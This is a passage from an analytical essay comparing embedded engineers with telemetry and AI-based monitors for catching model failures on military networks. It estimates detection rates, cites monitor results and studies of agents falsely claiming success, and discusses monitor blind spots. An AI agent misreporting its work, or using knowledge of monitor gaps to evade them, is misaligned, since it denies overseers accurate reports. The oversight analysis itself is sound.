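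GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people use AI on secret networks. The platform's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Engineers working on it face fewer barriers to reporting than those on a classified network, and they don't need a security clearance to read an ordinary prompt. That may change soon, because the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, according to Harper.

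Users had also created hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform by June. When an agent fails while filling in forms overnight, staff have no user to watch, so they can observe a smaller share of a deployment as users hand more work to agents.

### The same exercise for telemetry

Automatic monitoring loses failures too, and adds false alarms. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are failures. A monitoring classifier catches 60 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else:

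True alarms = 100 × 0.6 = 60

False alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers have to check about 1,060 alarms to find 60 failures, so fewer than 6 per cent of alarms are real. At five minutes each, the review takes about 88 hours, or more than two working weeks for one person. The classifier wrongly flags only about 0.1 per cent of harmless interactions, but failures are rare enough that false alarms still outnumber real ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent, the review would take about 13 hours. If the rate stayed at 0.1 per cent but there were 10 failures instead of 100, reviewers would do almost the same work to find six.

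On a classified network, only cleared people with a need-to-know can do that review. They are likely to be the same few people who could otherwise sit with users or test the model, and the customer may want its own staff to do the review. Automation therefore still requires cleared people, but it changes how they spend their time.

An alarm on a closed network also has to become a report before it helps the developer. To put the two channels on the same footing, suppose that reviewers recognise half of the real failures among the alarms, and that release and routing work as before. The system records everything by itself, so that step loses nothing:

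0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084

About 8.4 per cent of failures reach the right team, 60 times the share that embedded staff deliver. The classifier covers 30 times as much of the use, and automatic recording doubles the advantage. With one release decision per failure type, the two channels compare as follows:

| Times the failure occurs | Embedded staff | Telemetry on the customer's network |
|---|---|---|
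| 1 | 0.14% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 36% |
| 100 | 12% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 40% |

Telemetry is far better than engineers' reports at finding failures that happen a few times, but it has almost no advantage for very common ones because both channels depend on the same reviewer. If the developer runs the monitoring and its cleared staff are allowed to read the alarms, they can start diagnosing a failure without any information being released. This is a good reason to want an arrangement like the safety stack OpenAI describes.

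The table favours the classifier by assuming that each failure has a 60 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, whatever its type. A real classifier is built to detect particular things, and may catch nearly every attempt to get weapons advice but miss every case in which the model drops the word "not". If it always catches six types in ten and always misses the others, telemetry's ceiling for common failures falls from 40 to 24 per cent, close to the 20 per cent ceiling for staff under the same assumption. If staff and the classifier miss different types, using both raises the ceiling to about 32 per cent.

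### What Microsoft learned from automatic crash reports

The best measurements of automatic reporting come from ordinary software and are now dated. Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, collects data when a program crashes or hangs and sends it to the company if the user or an administrator agrees. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the system's first ten years, over which it grew to cover about a billion computers.

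The researchers examined data from seven Microsoft products, including Windows, Word and Excel. A bug that the system reported was 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than one that a person reported directly. They thought this was because an automatic report shows what was happening inside the program, whereas a person describes the symptoms. Tyre and von Hippel's factory engineer made the same complaint about operators who could see only that a machine was "not placing right".

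The ratio probably overstates the case against embedded engineers. The people in the comparison were not necessarily specialists who could record a model version, find a substitute input and repeat the failure. The automatic reports may also have concerned more common bugs, which Microsoft tended to fix first. Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get* (2010) describes each report the system collected as "basically a vote" for fixing that failure. The researchers were also Microsoft employees assessing a system they had helped to build.

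Automatic reports also get lost. Glerum and colleagues estimated, using data from more than 100,000 computers, that Windows XP users submitted 40 to 50 per cent of error reports. Users of its successor, Vista, submitted 70 to 80 per cent, and a feature that let people agree once to all future reports had almost doubled the opt-in rate. A developer that has to ask a customer's permission for each record might likewise gain more from one standing agreement than from better software.

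The system was especially useful for showing how common a problem was. In 2007 it began to receive crash reports from computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer already knew about the fault and had published a description of it, but did not realise how often it could happen until Microsoft showed it the figures. The manufacturer then released a fix immediately, and within two days the reports fell to 20 per cent of their peak. The Patriot project office made a similar misjudgement about a known fault, but most Patriot users in that war had no data recorders to collect the evidence that could have corrected it.

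Numbers sometimes helped identify a cause too. Microsoft received many reports of crashes in one part of Windows and found that 96 per cent of the affected computers had the same third-party driver, a program that lets Windows use a device. The driver was far less common among computers in general, and its manufacturer then found an error in it. An engineer who examined only one of those computers would have seen a crash in Windows and might never have suspected the driver.

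Microsoft's system caught rare faults because it covered so many machines. Early on, it isolated bugs in Windows and Office that had existed for more than five years and that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory. A classified network with 200 users lacks that scale. The Microsoft team grouped reports that probably shared a cause, and assumed that any group with only one report was a sorting mistake, since in their experience real bugs always turned up more than once. At a small site, a real failure could easily turn up only once, and a developer that copied Microsoft's rule would discard it.

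Microsoft also had customers that wanted to keep their errors private. Its Corporate Error Reporting feature let an organisation collect reports on its own server and pass on some, all or none of them. An agency with a closed AI system is in a similar position. Building the reporting software can be easier than obtaining the reports, because the customer still decides which ones to release.

All of this evidence concerns failures that a computer can detect by itself, such as crashes, rather than fluent wrong answers. Even Microsoft, with a billion computers reporting, used the system alongside other ways of finding bugs.

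### Monitors for AI agents

Newer monitoring systems use AI models to review an agent's actions and judge whether something went wrong, so in principle they can find failures that leave no error code. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents allows the most direct comparison with human reports. According to IT Brief UK, the company ran it for five months on tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as incidents they had not reported.

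If that result held for customers' sites, human reports would add nothing to detection. The strength of the evidence depends on how many reports the employees made. If they made only 10, a monitor that misses one such case in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance of catching them all. If they made 300 and the monitor caught every one, it probably misses less than 1 per cent. The employees were also using coding agents inside OpenAI, which built the monitor and could read everything. An intelligence analyst might instead complain about a mistake in a summary, which the monitor didn't check for.

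Human review is scarce even in these favourable conditions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from the companies' own disclosures that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That rate is close to the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate assumed above, so the assumption looks fair. Spending five minutes on every flag would take more than 200 full-time reviewers, so people review only about 50 a week, or one in 2,000, often after an AI agent has done a first review. A classified site could also use an AI reviewer, but someone would have to approve and install it, and it might miss the same errors as the model it checks.

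Monitors also vary widely in how well they work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task that it has not. When each method was allowed to flag 10 per cent of runs on a benchmark, a simple detector based on word statistics found 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best AI judge. The simple detector was also more than 3,000 times faster and needed no graphics processor, so it would be fairly easy to run on a closed network.

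Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms, and the figures imply that about 7 per cent of all runs on the benchmark were false successes. If failures were as rare as the 100 per million assumed earlier, the same detector would find 72 of them in a million runs and raise nearly 54,000 false alarms, which would take about 4,500 hours to review. A developer should therefore ask how common failures were in the test before relying on any monitor's published accuracy.

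The reviewers' skill matters as much as the detector's accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) models businesses that let an agent handle some cases and send the rest to people. When it lowers the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases that need review rises by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent. In 311 of the 496 policies it examined, the agent then handles no cases. These are calculations, not observations of people at work, but they suggest that a cleared reviewer who can't judge the answers would waste much of what a good monitor finds.

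### What each channel is likely to miss

Embedded staff are better than telemetry at explaining a failure. Suppose a monitor reports that users at one site rejected 30 per cent of a model's summaries in May, up from 10 per cent in April. The model may have become worse, or a new supervisor may want summaries in a different format. If nobody typed the reason, it won't be in the log, but an engineer on site can ask the users.

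People are also better placed than telemetry to pick up what a user intended. Two officers might enter identical prompts asking for a summary of the same person's travel, one for an authorised investigation and the other out of a private grudge. An engineer who knows the office might notice that the second officer doesn't work on investigations, although users who are breaking the rules will probably hide it from the engineer too. Telemetry is better for monitoring agents, because a log of every command shows whether an agent looked for a password once or in every session, and no observer could follow every command.

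People have trouble spotting trends because that takes a count of successes as well as failures. An engineer who visits in March and June may feel that the model has become less reliable, but users could just as well have started giving it harder documents. Telemetry can compare failure rates on the same kind of document before and after an update. Microsoft used telemetry to track a change that it could not have measured by asking users. Reports caused by one piece of malware climbed from zero to almost 1.2 million a day in February 2007, then fell below 100,000 within three days of Microsoft releasing a remedy.

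Neither channel is automatically independent of the customer. Embedded staff depend on the customer for site access and often for goodwill. Telemetry is independent only if the developer controls the monitor and can read its output. Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic says it cannot see, so its telemetry depends on the customer at least as much as an engineer would. But a customer can't charm software or wear it down. A customer can hide a failure from an engineer by not mentioning it, but to hide one from a monitor it must switch the monitor off or withhold its records, and the gap may be visible later.

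Secrecy affects the two channels differently. A table of error rates is easier to release than an account of an operation. Full logs are harder to release, because an AI system's answers can be more sensitive than anything it read. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gives the hypothetical example of a system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records. If someone asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, the system produces a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. A log of such answers might need stronger protection than the databases they drew on.

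Microsoft's system offers a partial solution. Most of its reports contained only a label for the type of error, which the system counted, and programmers requested more data when they needed it. A classified site could likewise release a label and an error rate every month, and start the slow review of a full example only when the rate was high enough to worry someone.

### A small site with few users

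The case for letting engineers replace telemetry is strongest at a small site whose work matters a great deal. If 20 analysts each send the model 25 prompts a day, an engineer can read half of the 500 answers in just over four hours, at a minute each, and ask the analysts about the doubtful ones. An engineer who knows the subject might recognise 70 per cent of the failures in that half and record 80 per cent of those. Reviewers who know the engineer might release 60 per cent of the recorded failures, and 90 per cent of the released reports might reach the right team. About 15 per cent of all failures would then reach that team, over 100 times the share in the first estimate.

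Such a site produces 10,000 interactions in a month of 20 working days. At 100 failures per million, it would have one failure a month, which is too few to tune a classifier or tell whether an update had helped. If the likely failures are subtle mistranslations, an ordinary monitoring classifier might catch none of them, and the engineer's 15 per cent would be a gain of 15 percentage points over the classifier.

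Some military teams already work in roughly this way, though with government staff. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force embeds with units and builds tools beside the people who will use them. MeriTalk reports that the task force built an AI agent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, while working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and that the agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. People that close to the work would probably notice if the agent often got things wrong, but the published result covers time saved, not errors. The task force also relies on trained "champions" to take its tools to other units, so a tool may soon be running where none of its builders can see it.

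Even in this case, the engineer can replace only the classifier and the people who review its alarms, not the log. The engineer can read half of the answers only if the system has stored them. At an air-gapped site that kept no record of prompts and answers, the engineer would have to go back to watching screens, with perhaps a twentieth of the coverage.

The arrangement also depends on people doing the work at a human pace. If each of the 20 analysts starts an agent that takes 500 steps overnight, the engineer will have 10,000 new steps to read in the morning. At a minute each, that would take about 167 hours, so having few users would no longer keep the engineer's workload manageable.

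### A large platform

The case against substituting engineers' reports for telemetry is strongest on a platform with hundreds of thousands of regular users. Embedded staff there can see only a tiny, non-random share of the use. They sit in the offices that asked for help, where users have had training and managers want the project to succeed. A failure that mostly affects neglected offices could happen thousands of times without an engineer encountering it, so the first estimate's 75 per cent would be far too optimistic for that kind of failure.

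More engineers would not solve this unless the developer could also choose where to send them, and even then they couldn't tell how common a failure was. A monitor is practical at this scale. With the error rates assumed above, reviewing every alarm from 50 million prompts over six months would take four or five full-time reviewers, compared with 80 to check 2 per cent of the prompts without a monitor.

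Engineers are worth keeping because they can notice failures that the monitor's designers didn't think of, but this doesn't show that they could do the monitor's job. An engineer who discovers that long summaries lose negatives can describe the pattern, and software can then search every log for it. Without the software, the developer would learn that the failure exists but not whether it had happened 10 times or 10,000.

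### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

A developer and a customer could measure most of the inputs to these estimates in a few months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting artificial failures among the cases that human overseers review and counting how many they catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, since tired reviewers will approve almost anything. At an AI deployment site, the customer could add known wrong answers to the logs that engineers read, while keeping those answers away from anyone who might act on them.

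It makes sense to test each step separately. If only 0.14 per cent of failures get through, planting 1,000 would produce one or two reports, too few to learn from. Planting fifty would be enough to show whether engineers recognise about half of them or hardly any, and the reviewers' own records would show what share of reports they release.

Comparing the two channels at the same site could help estimate how many failures both miss. Suppose engineers find 20 failures in a sample of logs, without seeing the monitor's results, and the monitor flagged 12 of them. This suggests the monitor catches about 60 per cent of failures. If it flagged 60 real failures in the whole sample, the total is probably about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two channels together found 68, so both missed about 32.

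Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the engineers and the monitor find failures independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the true total is higher than 100, perhaps much higher. The customer could do the whole calculation on site and release only the final percentage, which the developer could use to judge how much to trust a month with few or no reports.
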